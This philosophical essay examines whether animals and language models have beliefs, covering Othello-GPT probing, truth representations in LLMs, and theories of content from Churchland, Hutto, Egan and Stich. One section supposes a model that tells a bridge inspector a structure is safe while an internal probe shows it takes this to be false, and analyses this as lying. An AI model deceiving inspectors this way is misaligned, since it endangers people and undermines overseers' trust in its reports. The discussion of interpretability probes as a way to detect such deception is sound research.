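Superficialists can accept that the machine is possible but disagree with Block about what follows. Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, thought that a robot that behaved in every way essential to a speaker would know a language as much as we do, however different its mechanisms. Someone who agrees could say that Block's machine has beliefs, and that this seems absurd only because we picture a filing cabinet and forget how much the machine can do. On Schwitzgebel's account, the machine might have no ordinary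 beliefs because it has no experiences, but still have many of the tendencies that make up belief*. Block could then ask whether those tendencies include drawing conclusions or only typing conclusions that somebody else drew.

### Reading a board from a network

Language models are not machines of Block's kind, even though they are trained on a great deal of human writing. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the same design on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Othello has four possible opening moves, and in one test the researchers left every game that began with one of them out of the training data. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the network did equally well on those games, so it can't just have been looking up games from its training.

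To find out how the network, called Othello-GPT, chose its moves, the researchers used probes. As a network processes a move or a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h₁ to hₙ. The simplest kind of probe gives each number a weight and computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b.

A score above zero means yes, for instance that a certain square is black. Researchers adjust the weights and the constant *b* on examples with known answers, then test the probe on new ones. The probe takes only the numbers inside the network as input, not the text. Li's team used somewhat more complicated probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

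Even if the network stored only a record of the moves, a powerful enough probe could have learned the rules of Othello and calculated the board from that record. To test this, the researchers changed the numbers inside the network to match a slightly different board. The network's predictions then shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have reached it. This is good evidence that the network was using the board information the probes had found.

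Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from rival theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them:

- Inner states carry information about the world, as Othello-GPT's do about the board.
- These states help to cause what the system does, as the altered boards show.
- They lead to one another in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Researchers who traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it answered some questions by combining separately stored facts, and that it picked out rhyming words before writing the line that led up to them.
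- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent. When researchers gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, examples of how to describe reds by numbers, it could work out the numbers for blues.
- A process of selection produced them. Training keeps the settings that improve a network's predictions, a little as evolution keeps traits that help animals to survive.

This is a strong case that such networks contain representations. But the evidence comes from several models, and nobody has shown that a single state meets all five conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein also report contrary results. Some researchers think that Othello-GPT relies on thousands of narrow rules as well as a model of the board, and some models that learned "A is B" couldn't produce "B is A". Goldstein and Levinstein think that models represent the world, but they leave open whether models have beliefs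 and desires, because it isn't clear that their behaviour is stable enough.

### Looking for what a model takes to be true

A network can represent a board position without having a belief about it. David Chalmers (2025) uses the term "propositional interpretability" for explaining AI systems by what they believe, want and so on, and he suggests that researchers aim for a log of all such states as they change over time. The log would have to record whether a model believes that Paris is in France or is only considering it, which requires more than finding something in the model that stands for Paris.

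Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for identifying an inner mark that distinguishes what a model treats as true. A candidate can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy requires that the mark mostly appears with true sentences on subjects the model should have learned about. Coherence requires that it doesn't appear with both a sentence and its negation, and that it stays the same when someone rephrases the sentence. Uniformity requires that it works the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use requires that the model relies on it to produce its output, which researchers can test by altering the mark and checking whether the model's answers change.

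They grant that many accounts of belief don't require inner representations. They recommend looking inside models because researchers can inspect and alter every number in them, and because models' behaviour provided little evidence at the time. The second reason is weaker now that models carry out long tasks with software tools.

Early attempts to find such a mark failed. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, and the probes did well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", but the test sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent (guessing would give about 50). This happened even when they trained the probes on some negated sentences.

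Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) trained a probe without telling it which sentences were true. Roughly, they required the probabilities the probe gave to a sentence and to that sentence's negation to add up to one. This method also proved fragile. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many properties besides truth meet this requirement, such as being what most Westerners believe.

Later work suggests why negation caused so much trouble. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a study by Bürger and colleagues, who found two directions connected with truth in the activity of language models. One separates true sentences from false ones in general, while the other reverses for negated sentences. In a simplified version, each sentence gets one number for each direction:

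| Sentence | General | Reversing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on sentences without "not" can succeed by adding the two numbers, but the sum is useless for sentences with "not". If the training includes both kinds, the probe can learn to use the general direction alone, which gives the right answer for all four. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark also found that truth has a clear structure in sufficiently large models, and that altering that structure changes whether a model treats a statement as true.

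So models may still have a representation of truth despite the failure with negation, but the later results don't show that they have beliefs. Friedman and Duede object that researchers can't use a probe to distinguish believing something from merely acting on it for present purposes, and that they have to observe behaviour in many situations to find out.

A probe also finds only what researchers have trained it to look for. Newer methods partly avoid this limit. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the "activation oracles" of Karvonen and colleagues (2026), who trained language models to take another network's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. The oracles could detect undesirable tendencies that further training had introduced into a network, although nobody had trained the oracles on those cases. This is progress towards Chalmers's log. But an oracle's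 answers are the output of a language model, so researchers still have to check them by intervening on the network or observing what it does.

### When a probe and behaviour disagree

Suppose a model tells an inspector that a bridge is safe, while a well-tested probe classifies "The bridge is safe" as something the model takes to be false. Representationalists have a simple explanation for this. They can say the model believes the bridge is unsafe and is lying. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly suggest that a model that gives different answers in different conversations might have stable beliefs that it doesn't always express.

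Dispositionalists and interpretivists can also say that the model is lying. For them, what a model believes depends on everything it does and would do, not on one answer. If the model has been told to protect a driver and advises them to take another route, or if it plans repairs to the bridge when it controls the budget, they have their own reasons to think it believes the bridge is unsafe. A good probe would then be a quick way to find out about the rest of its behaviour.

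Suppose instead that the model acts as if the bridge were safe, whatever its instructions and whatever is at stake, and only the probe indicates otherwise. Dispositionalists would say that the probe is wrong. They can point out that researchers calibrated it on sentences such as "Paris is in France" by assuming that the model's beliefs about them were true, an assumption Herrmann and Levinstein compare to Davidson's principle of charity. A representationalist might trust the probe anyway, because instruments often remain reliable in cases beyond those used to calibrate them. But an inner mark that makes no difference to what the model does fails Herrmann and Levinstein's test of use, so they would have little reason to call it a belief.

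The two sides disagree more sharply about a pair of models that behave alike in every possible situation, but only one of them has an inner mark for truth. A superficialist who goes by behaviour alone would say both have the same beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein think it would be much less helpful to attribute beliefs to the model without the mark. A strict representationalist would say that model has no beliefs.

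## Views that doubt mental representation or belief itself

A philosopher can deny that anything in a dog's brain stands for a cat and still say that the dog thinks the cat is up the oak. Jay Garfield likewise keeps belief but wants to get rid of representation. In *Intention (Doing Away with Mental Representation)*, he points out that Paul Churchland, the Canadian philosopher best known for arguing that there are no beliefs, nevertheless holds that brains are full of representations.

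### Eliminativism and fictionalism

In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), Churchland argues that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory, usually called folk psychology, which explains behaviour by hidden causes. Chemists once explained burning in a similar way, by a substance called phlogiston that escaped from whatever burned. When they understood oxygen, they concluded that phlogiston did not exist, rather than revising their account of it. Churchland expects neuroscience to lead us to the same conclusion about belief, because folk psychology tells us almost nothing about sleep, learning or mental illness and has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks. If he is right, neither the dog nor its owner thinks the cat is up the oak.

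Churchland describes patterns of activity across many nerve cells instead of beliefs. For example, three kinds of cell in the human eye respond to colour, so we can treat each colour as a point in a space whose three coordinates are the cells' levels of activity. He thinks the brain has hundreds or thousands of such spaces, which are gradually shaped by experience and used for both perception and movement. A dog's brain might register a cat as a point close to the points for other cats, without containing anything like a sentence.

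Critics often object that eliminativism refutes itself, since Churchland seems to believe that there are no beliefs. He compares this to arguing that someone who denies that living things contain a "vital spirit" must be wrong, because without one he would be dead. The critics are assuming the theory he is attacking. This is a fair reply, but he still needs to explain what he is doing when he asserts his view.

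Few philosophers now defend eliminativism. In *Unreal Beliefs*, their introduction to a journal issue on the nature of belief, Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski explain that neither daily life nor the sciences of the mind seem able to do without the concept. But a concept we can't do without might still be mistaken. Glock and the dispositionalists have a better answer. They take a dog's thought to be an ability or a pattern in what the dog does, not something posited to explain its behaviour, as phlogiston was posited to explain burning. If they are right, learning how the dog's brain works can't show that it has no thoughts, just as learning how legs work can't show that nobody limps. Churchland could still argue that the pattern is less regular than we suppose, but his evidence would have to come from how dogs behave.

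Fictionalists take the milder view that talk of beliefs is a useful fiction. For them, saying what the dog thinks is like saying that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, which is right within the story but not literally true. Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski describe a worry that this view, too, refutes itself. To tell a story from a report, people seem to need different attitudes to each, such as pretending one and believing the other, but fictionalists say that such attitudes aren't real. A fictionalist might answer that the difference lies in what people do. For example, nobody writes to Holmes expecting a detective to answer. But a dispositionalist would explain the difference between pretending and believing in much the same way, which makes it hard to see why belief should count as fiction.

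### Representation as a metaphor

Garfield thinks philosophers have forgotten that representation is a metaphor. In the ordinary sense, we use representations when we can't have the thing itself. He sends his parents photographs of their grandchildren, for example, because flights are expensive. A thought about the children can't substitute for them in this way, because if his mother asks how his son looks, he can't answer by telling her to think about the boy. And when the children are in front of him, they are already present, so he sees no need for an inner item to present them again. If seeing them required such an item, something in him would apparently have to notice it, and might need another representation to do so.

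Experiments on "mental rotation" seem to count against Garfield's view. When people judge whether two drawings show the same arrangement of blocks, they take longer the further they would have to turn one to match the other. Psychologists often infer that people turn an inner picture. Garfield answers that imagining blocks uses many of the same brain processes as seeing them, and that these processes may change gradually as the imagined blocks turn, without any inner picture turning. So the timings alone don't establish that an inner picture exists. They do suggest that the brain goes through a series of states that corresponds to a rotation, and many representationalists would call those states a representation.

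The philosopher John Haugeland, whom Garfield discusses, reserves the word "representation" for states that stand in for something that may be absent and that belong to a wider system of such stand-ins. In his example, a dog called Sheila glimpses a ball of paper thrown across the room and lunges. Haugeland suggests that she applied her representation of a tennis ball to the paper, and that she might realise her mistake when she catches it. Garfield doubts that we need an inner representation to explain this, since we can say that she took the paper for a ball because it was moving like one and she is used to chasing balls.

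Malcolm's dog is a harder case for Garfield than Sheila is. The thing Sheila lunges at is in the room, but there is no cat in the oak to guide the dog's barking, so something in the dog must keep it at the tree. Garfield can say that this is a lasting change in the dog, but he can't appeal to the cat's presence.

### Minds directed at things but without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend "radical enactivism". Enactivists think of a mind as an organism's way of actively dealing with its surroundings, and the radicals add that the most basic kind of mind has no content. Their argument starts from the claim that carrying information is not the same as saying something. A tree's rings carry information about its age, for example, but they are not a statement that it is eighty years old. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Radicalizing Enactivism*, a review of their earlier book, explains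 that we can learn from reliable correspondence when an inner state will occur, but not what it means.

Many philosophers try to close this gap with biological function, as Dretske did for bacteria. In *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), Hutto and Myin accept that frogs' tongues evolved to flick out *for* catching flies, so a frog that flicks at a pellet has failed. But something can fail without misrepresenting anything, as a heart does when it stops pumping. The frog's evolutionary history also doesn't tell us whether its inner state means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". Hutto and Myin think this question has no answer because the frog targets flies without its inner state meaning anything.

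Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, use this idea to solve a puzzle about where content comes from. Suppose, as Davidson thought, that thoughts with content depend on social practices such as speaking a language. A child has to use its mind to join these practices, so if every mind needs content, no child could begin. Hutto and Satne reply that the child begins with a more primitive "intentionality", the philosophers' word for a mind's being directed at something. The child can reach for a ball or follow its mother's gaze without having any thought that could be true or false. Content comes later, when the child learns practices in which people hold one another to standards of truth. Hutto and his colleagues think that adults who talk have beliefs with content, though frogs and newborn babies don't, so they are not eliminativists about belief.

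In *Demystifying Davidson*, Hutto and Satne (2017) think that dogs have attitudes without content. They retell Malcolm's story with a cat that slips out of the tree unseen while the dog goes on barking. They agree with Davidson that nothing in the dog's behaviour justifies one account of what it believes over many others. Davidson also said that we lack a vocabulary for whatever comes before thought, and Hutto and Satne offer one. The dog, they say, has contentless attitudes that are directed at the cat and the tree and richly connected with what it feels and wants. On their account, when we say the dog thinks "that the cat is up the tree", we pick out the parts of the situation at which it is directed.

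But being directed at the cat and the tree doesn't distinguish a dog that takes the cat to be *up* the tree from one that takes it to be *behind* the tree. The first dog looks up into the branches and the second runs round the trunk, and the natural way to state the difference is to say where each dog takes the cat to be. Hutto and Satne could say that the dogs are directed at different parts of the garden, but each dog could still be wrong about where the cat is, which looks very much like having a false thought.

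The two sides may mean different things by "content". Glock means what an animal believes, and he requires only that its behaviour can show it. Hutto and his colleagues also require norms of truth, which they trace to practices like those in which speakers hold one another accountable. The dog's attitude has content only on Glock's weaker requirement, though both sides agree about what the dog does. The dispute still matters, because if the stronger requirement is right, anyone who says "the dog falsely believes that the cat is up the oak" credits the dog with more than it has.

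The account of how content arises also has critics. In *Hard Problems of Intentionality*, Rowlands (2015) argues that primitive intentionality is problematic and that Hutto and Satne don't show how to get from it to content. In *Being Clear on Content*, Coelho Mollo (2015) objects that they overlook states that have content but fall short of beliefs and desires. In *From Deed to Word*, Moyal-Sharrock uses Wittgenstein to argue that practices with content are a further extension of action. If so, these practices don't make human minds different in kind from simpler ones, and there is less reason to distinguish sharply between the dog and its owner.

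### The objection from animal minds

In *Neo-Pragmatism, Primitive Intentionality and Animal Minds* (2018), Laura Danón grants that primitive intentionality may be enough for frogs, but her "objection from animal minds" is that it isn't enough for many other species. She argues that if an animal responded to an object without taking it to be one way rather than another, it should respond in the same way each time, unless something like a broken leg or a predator interfered. Woodpecker finches, however, vary their response. They use twigs to get larvae out of holes, and if a twig is too long or has side branches that stop it going in, they shorten it or break the branches off.

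Hutto could answer that the finches respond to combinations of properties, so that a short smooth twig produces a different response from a long branched one. Danón replies that twigs also differ in colour, texture and leaves, and that we need to know which differences will matter. If we suppose the bird takes the twig to be too long, we can predict it will also strip off plastic leaves that get in the way, even if it has never seen plastic leaves.

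Her stronger example is an experiment by Nicola Clayton and colleagues on scrub jays, the species that hid nuts where it had gone without breakfast. The jays hid crickets in one side of an ice-cube tray filled with sand and peanuts in the other. They prefer fresh crickets to peanuts, but crickets rot. The researchers let them search after either one day, when the crickets were still good, or four days, when they weren't. In the first two trials, most birds went to the crickets first even after four days. By the third trial, all of them went to the peanuts first after four days, while most still went to the crickets first after one day.

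The birds couldn't see whether the buried crickets were fresh. Danón argues that they had to remember what they had hidden, where, and how long ago, and connect all of this to the same crickets. They took the crickets to be fresh or rotten. They were wrong at first about how long crickets last, and they learned from the mistake. She concludes that the birds' states of mind can be correct or incorrect and present things as being a certain way, which is what philosophers usually mean by content. She doesn't think this content must have the structure of a sentence.

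According to Danón, Hutto and Myin already allow that animals can learn, and even use inner stand-ins for absent things, so long as truth plays no part in the explanation. They could therefore reply that finding rotten crickets changed the jays' brains, so that a tray they had filled four days earlier drew them to one side and one filled the day before drew them to the other. On this account, the birds gave up a way of searching that had failed, as any animal does when it learns by trial and error, and a search can fail without the bird having a false belief.

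Myin made a similar reply to the neuroscientist Eric Thomson in the comments on one of the Hutto and Myin blog posts. Thomson described young songbirds that listen to an adult's song and may then go for months without singing. When they start, they sing badly, but they slowly come to match the song they heard, unless they are deaf by then. He inferred that the brain stores a template of the song and compares the bird's own singing with it. Myin answered that hearing the adult changed the bird's brain in ways that affected its later learning, and that calling these changes stored information explains nothing more. Thomson seems to have the better argument, because a bird that corrects its singing needs a standard to correct it against, and Myin's answer doesn't explain what that standard is.

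The songbirds are evidence for an inner representation, but not obviously for a thought. The jays are more relevant to the people watching the dog, because the researchers found out what the birds took to be so from where they searched. That favours Danón over Hutto on whether animals without language can take things to be a certain way. But the jays' searches don't show that a jay does this by having an inner item with the content "these crickets are fresh". Danón credits the jays with stored representations, but Glock could count these as vehicles of the birds' abilities.

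### Content as a gloss

The American philosopher Frances Egan thinks that brains do contain representations that cause behaviour, but that the content of these representations depends partly on what we want to explain. In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), she calls the attribution of content a "gloss", an explanatory comment that a theorist adds for practical reasons.

Suppose a circuit in the dog's brain takes in two pairs of numbers, in the form of nerve cells' firing rates, and subtracts one pair from the other. Given (9, 3) and (4, 1), it produces (5, 2). A computational theory of the circuit states that it subtracts and describes how its parts do so. In this dog the inputs come from the eyes and joints and the output goes to the leg muscles, so a scientist might add the gloss that (9, 3) stands for the cat's position, (4, 1) for the dog's, and (5, 2) for how far forward and up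 the dog has to leap. If the same circuit were connected to an animal's ears, it would still subtract, but the scientist would need a different gloss. Egan therefore holds, in her Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, that the same kind of state could have had another content or none, and that no special relation has to connect it with what it represents.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call Egan's realism about the inner items and her pragmatism about their content "uneasy bedfellows". A state is a representation only if it represents something, so it is odd to say that a state really is a representation but that what it represents depends on an explainer's purposes. Egan can answer that the state and its effects are real, and that "representation" is a useful word for the state. An opponent may then ask why we should use the word. *Deflating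 deflationism about mental representation* argues that if this deflationary approach is right, we have reason to accept the radical enactivists' claim that some cognition has no content.

Egan's view is awkward for representationalists who hope to find out exactly what the dog thinks by looking inside it. The circuit doesn't determine whether (9, 3) stands for the position of a cat or of something furry. A scientist who had to choose would look at what the dog does with the result, which is the same evidence the people at the window use.

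But Egan applies the idea to everyday explanations too. Figdor, introducing an interview about *Deflating Mental Representation*, reports that Egan considers these glosses indispensable in common-sense psychology but thinks we shouldn't take them literally. If that covers "the dog thinks the cat is up the oak", the remark is useful but not literally true, and Egan is closer to the fictionalists than her realism about inner causes suggests. Glock would deny that the remark is a gloss on a brain state, since it is about the dog and people could make it before anyone knew what brains do.

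### Beliefs that exist but are not real

In *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), the philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko argues that beliefs are not real, though he agrees that we can truly say what people believe. By "real" he means belonging to a natural kind, a class such as gold whose members have enough in common that what we learn from some of them applies to the rest. David Lewis's very strict standard requires natural kinds to reduce to fundamental physics. Richard Boyd's looser standard requires only a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together, as inheritance does for the features of a species. Posłajko argues that belief fails both tests. Chairs aren't a natural kind either, but it is still true that there are chairs, and there are beliefs in the same undemanding sense.

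Like Schwitzgebel, Posłajko says that belief reports describe tendencies to act, think and feel. But he thinks ordinary people take each belief to be a separate representation, stored inside a person, which causes behaviour because of its content. He holds that there are no such things, so he wants us to change the concept of belief. On his view, if the people at the window mean their remark about the dog to include a claim about an item stored in its head, the remark is partly mistaken, however well it fits what the dog does.

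Several of the ten critics who replied in the 2025 journal issue deny that ordinary people mean any such thing. Annemarie Kalis considers the sentence "Mary quit smoking because she believes it is bad for her health". She argues that someone who says this isn't doing metaphysics, and that we shouldn't read a theory of inner causes into the word "because". She adds that people in different cultures explain actions differently. Schwitzgebel replies, more cautiously, that the everyday concept of belief has several aspects.

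Komorowska-Mach, in *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, suggests why the everyday concept of belief seems to imply more about what is inside us than it does. Infants follow what others are trying to do before they can talk, and some languages seem to have no word for belief, yet their speakers understand one another. She infers that we first grasp another person's outlook as a whole and divide it into separate beliefs only when we need to put it into words. We can explain actions by beliefs without treating beliefs as objects, just as we say that branches break because it is windy without thinking that an object called windiness hits them. Nobody asks exactly how many beliefs a friend has about the weather. She thinks most people assume that something inner lies behind behaviour but haven't decided what it is like. She finds the same indecision when people say that a moth believes a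 light bulb is the moon, or talk about what a language model believes.

The evidence from infants shows that people can understand others without the idea of separate inner beliefs, but it doesn't show what adults have in mind when they use the word "belief". The comparison with wind is more persuasive, since it shows that "because he believed it" can state a cause without naming an object. If so, Posłajko can keep his view of what beliefs are and drop his complaint about the people at the window.

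Other critics defend the reality of belief. Tadeusz Zawidzki proposes that natural selection might be the mechanism that holds belief's properties together, which would satisfy Boyd's test. Piotr Kozak argues that we need beliefs to explain why rules of rationality apply to what we do, and that only separate inner causes could provide this explanation. Witold Hensel doubts that asking whether belief is a natural kind can settle whether it is real. By a loose enough standard, belief may count as a natural kind, but so may categories that depend on human conventions, and then being a natural kind no longer shows that something is real in the relevant sense.

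Amir Horowitz accepts that beliefs are real inner states that cause behaviour, but denies that they are *about* anything. On his view, a state in the dog's brain with a structure rather like a sentence's made the dog run to the oak, but neither that state nor anything else has content. He goes further than Hutto, who denies content only to creatures outside certain social practices.

### Who denies what

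The table compares these positions with Glock's and Fodor's. "Contentful thought" here means believing or wanting that something is so.

| View | Beliefs | Contentful thought without language | Inner representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalism (Fodor) | Yes | Yes | Yes, and thoughts consist in having them |
| Non-representationalism (Glock) | Yes | Yes, if simple | Thoughts don't consist in having them |
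| Eliminativism (Churchland) | No | No | Yes, as patterns of nerve activity |
| Fictionalism | Only as a useful fiction | Only as a useful fiction | The view doesn't settle this |
| Radical enactivism (Hutto, Myin, Satne) | Yes, in people who have joined the right practices | No | None with content in basic minds |
| Deflationism (Egan) | Useful to speak of, but not literally | Only as a gloss | Yes, but their content is a gloss |
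| Irrealism (Posłajko) | They exist but are not a natural kind | The view allows it | Beliefs are not inner representations |
| Belief without content (Horowitz) | Yes, as inner structures | No | No, because the structures represent nothing |

Doubts about inner representations mostly help people who attribute thoughts from behaviour. If Garfield is right that we can do without inner representations, or Egan is right that their content depends on our purposes, then an observer who knows nothing about a dog's brain isn't thereby missing what makes it true that the dog thinks something. Posłajko's view also helps them, provided that ordinary reports of thoughts don't already include a claim about stored items.

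Churchland's doubt is the most sweeping, but it depends on treating belief as a hidden cause, which Glock and the dispositionalists reject. On Horowitz's view, the dog's claim to have beliefs is no weaker than its owner's. Radical enactivism is harder for Glock to answer, because its defenders can accept his whole account of what the dog does and deny only that the behaviour shows a thought with content. They can also point to the difficulty that led Stephen Stich to doubt that we can say what a dog believes about its bone. Glock's best answer is that the dog's looking up into the branches, and not behind the trunk, is enough to show one thing it takes to be true.

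## How exactly the content of a wordless thought can be stated

When the dog looks up into the branches, it shows that it thinks the cat is up there. It is harder to say how the dog thinks of that place. If the oak is the oldest thing in the garden, the dog's behaviour so far doesn't settle whether it thinks of the oak as an oak, a tree or the oldest thing there. Davidson raised the same difficulty in 1975 when he asked whether a dog that knows its master is home also knows that the president of the bank is home, if its master is the president of the bank.

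Opacity turns this difficulty into an argument against animal belief:

1. A creature believes something only if there is a fact about exactly what it believes.
2. Believing that the cat is up the oak differs from believing that it is up the oldest thing in the garden, even if these are the same tree.
3. Nothing a dog could do would show that it had one of these beliefs rather than the other.
4. So there is no fact about exactly what the dog believes, and it believes nothing.

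Fodor can accept the first three steps and reject the conclusion, because he thinks symbols in the dog's brain could settle what its behaviour leaves open. Glock and dispositionalists who go by behaviour alone can't give this reply, so the argument threatens them most. *Determinacy of content* (2020) treats the argument as the hard problem about animal intentionality and claims that nobody has rebutted it. In its reconstruction, crediting an animal with beliefs is empty unless something counts as the animal believing one specific thing rather than another.

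### Fido's bone

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, questions whether a dog has the concepts we use to state its beliefs. Fido watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, then goes out and paws at the spot. People naturally say he believes there is a meaty bone buried in the yard. But Fido presumably has no beliefs about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear, and he can't tell a real bone from a plastic one coated in flavoured soya. We would hesitate to say that a person so incurably ignorant about bones had beliefs about them. The same goes for meat, yards and burying, so no sentence seems to state what Fido believes.

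Armstrong had tried to avoid this problem by treating reports of animals' beliefs as *de re*. On his account, "Fido believes that his master is at the door" means that Fido has some idea that picks out his master, another that picks out the door, and a third that applies when one thing is at another. We don't know what these ideas are like, and Armstrong thought animal psychologists might need generations to find out.

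Stich objects that a *de re* report lets us swap only the names or descriptions of the thing a belief is about, whereas Armstrong also needs to swap the words for what the believer thinks about it. Suppose Jones believes that the department chairman is going to audit his class, and the people who will audit it are exactly those who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. It doesn't follow, on any reading, that Jones believes the chairman has seen a giant panda born in captivity. Stich admits that Armstrong could avoid this problem by inventing a new verb that allows such swaps.

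Stich's main objection is that the psychologists would not find what Armstrong wants. Suppose years of research let them list every combination of shape, hardness and chemistry that makes Fido treat something as a bone. They still couldn't say what he believes when he sees one. He knows no chemistry, so he doesn't believe that an object with those chemical properties is in front of him. Stich concludes that we can state what someone believes about a subject only if their other beliefs about it are largely like ours. This resembles Davidson's holism, except that Davidson required the beliefs to be mostly true rather than mostly like ours.

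Stich borrows his verdict on whether animals have beliefs from his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." Andrews and Radenovic count Stich among the opponents of animal belief, but he makes an equally good case for it. Fido's states arise from perception, combine with his desires and lead to action, much as a person's beliefs do. Our ordinary concept of belief requires both this role and a content we can state, and Stich thinks it gives no answer when a state has the role but we can't state its content.

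Stich thinks it would be uncomfortable either to require that a belief have a content we can state or to drop that requirement. If we require it, then a future scientist explaining a theory utterly unlike ours has no beliefs about it, and psychologists would have to sort creatures by how closely they resemble us. But if a dog like Fido can have beliefs whose content nobody can state, Stich sees no obvious way for them to be true or false.

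This second drawback is smaller than it looks. Suppose someone has dug up the bone and left only soil. Fido is then wrong whether he thinks there is a bone there, something meaty or something good to chew, so we can tell that he is wrong without choosing between these descriptions. The choice affects whether he is right only in unusual cases, such as when somebody has buried a plastic bone. Fellows discusses a similar case in *Animal Belief*, in which Fido rushes up to a piece of bone-shaped plastic. Fellows denies that Fido literally believes there is a bone on the lawn, but grants that this belief may be the best explanation of what Fido does.

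### Inexact reports and inexact thoughts

Andrews and Radenovic reply that Stich requires a believer to know too much. A child can pick out the chicken bones on her plate, and perhaps understands that the bone she broke in her leg is similar, without knowing what bones are for. Her doctor knows far more about bones, but he readily says that she believes she broke one.

The example shows that nobody needs to be an expert to have beliefs about bones. It is less helpful with Fido, because the child can overcome her ignorance. She uses the word "bone", and she can ask her doctor what bones do and accept his answer. Stich could say that we credit her with our concept because she is on the way to having it. To extend the conclusion to the dog, one has to show that a creature can think about bones without ever being able to learn what we know about them.

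Glock's reply, which makes no comparison with a learner, distinguishes two ways in which "The dog thinks the cat is up the oak" can be inexact. The sentence might roughly report an exact thought, as Armstrong believed, or it might report a thought that is no more exact than the dog's behaviour. The second possibility fits Glock's principle that an animal can have only thoughts it could show. If nothing the dog could do would distinguish thinking "up the oak" from thinking "up the tree", it has a slightly simpler thought than either sentence reports. Likewise, a thirsty man may want a drink without wanting tea or water in particular, and it would be silly to conclude that he wants nothing.

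So Glock can say that there is a fact about what the dog thinks, but that it is less fine-grained than the differences between English sentences. He can also say that the dog's looking up already counts as believing one thing rather than another. The drawback is that "oak" in the report then identifies the tree for the listener more than it describes how the dog thinks of it. This seems minor, and it agrees with how people talk. Asked whether the dog really knows that the tree is an oak, the people at the window would probably say no but stand by their remark.

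Rowlands and Monsó, in *Animals as Reflexive Thinkers*, concede more to the sceptic. They retell Malcolm's story with a squirrel and a dog called Hugo. If Hugo represents squirrels as things to chase, which is an empirical guess, he thinks something like "the chase-able thing is up there", and we aren't strictly correct when we say he believes the squirrel is in the tree. But they think we are close enough to the truth to explain what he does.

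To make "close enough" exact, they borrow the Twin Earth thought experiment, which imagines a planet just like ours except that a different liquid, which they call "retaw", fills its rivers and taps. It would be wrong to say that a man there drinks because he believes *water* will quench his thirst, since he has never come across water. But this would be much nearer the truth than saying he believes that water is poisonous, because the two liquids reliably share properties such as wetness, so that whenever water is wet, retaw is too.

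Likewise, Rowlands and Monsó say that our sentence *tracks* Hugo's thought if the truth of the sentence guarantees the truth of what he thinks, and does so because the properties involved are reliably connected. Squirrels are reliably things for Hugo to chase, and things in trees are reliably up, so "the squirrel is in the tree" tracks his thought. A sentence can do this even if we don't know how Hugo thinks of squirrels.

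Tracking runs in one direction only, which causes trouble when the dog is mistaken, as Malcolm's dog is. Suppose the squirrel Hugo chased has gone, but another is asleep in the branches. If Hugo thinks only that there is something to chase up there, he is right, although our sentence about the first squirrel is false. Tracking is also too easy to achieve. If Hugo thought merely that there was something in the garden, "the squirrel is in the tree" would track that too, but it would be a very misleading account of his thought. We rule out such an unspecific thought because he is barking up one particular tree, so his behaviour, not the tracking, makes the report a good explanation. If his behaviour shows that much, Glock can reasonably say that a suitably modest report is true.

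Another way to deal with the mismatch is to stop expecting the content of a thought to have the structure of a sentence. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001), a dissertation, considers two theories that allow this: Stalnaker's, which uses possible worlds, and the "situation semantics" of Jon Barwise and John Perry. On Stalnaker's theory, the content of a belief is the set of possible ways for things to be in which the belief would be true. A dog that takes the cat to be up the tree rules out the possibilities in which the cat is behind the trunk, but it might not rule out those in which the tree is an elm. An inexact belief is one that rules out fewer possibilities. We still use a sentence to pick out the set, but we needn't suppose that the dog has anything like that sentence in mind.

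### What Alex could tell apart

Whichever theory we prefer, we have to find out which distinctions an animal makes. Andrews and Radenovic recommend a test that the philosopher Colin Allen proposed in 1999. He thinks we may reasonably credit an animal with a concept of trees, for example, if it meets three conditions:

- It systematically tells some trees from some things that aren't trees.
- It can detect some of its own mistakes in doing this.
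- It can learn to tell them apart better because it can detect these mistakes.

A young chimpanzee would qualify as having a concept of nuts if it sometimes picked up a stone instead of a nut, noticed the mistake and chose more carefully next time.

In some of the best-known work on animals' concepts, the American psychologist Irene Pepperberg taught Alex, an African grey parrot, to answer questions aloud. When she showed him a red block and a red key and asked "What's same?", he said "color". He could also answer with words for shape and material, and say what was different. In tests that Pepperberg published in 1987, he was right about 70 to 77 per cent of the time on pairs of familiar objects that she hadn't used in training, and 82 to 85 per cent of the time on pairs with unfamiliar combinations of colour, shape and material. Guessing among the three words would have given about 33 per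 cent. His answers depended on the question as well as on the objects, so he wasn't just naming whatever stood out.

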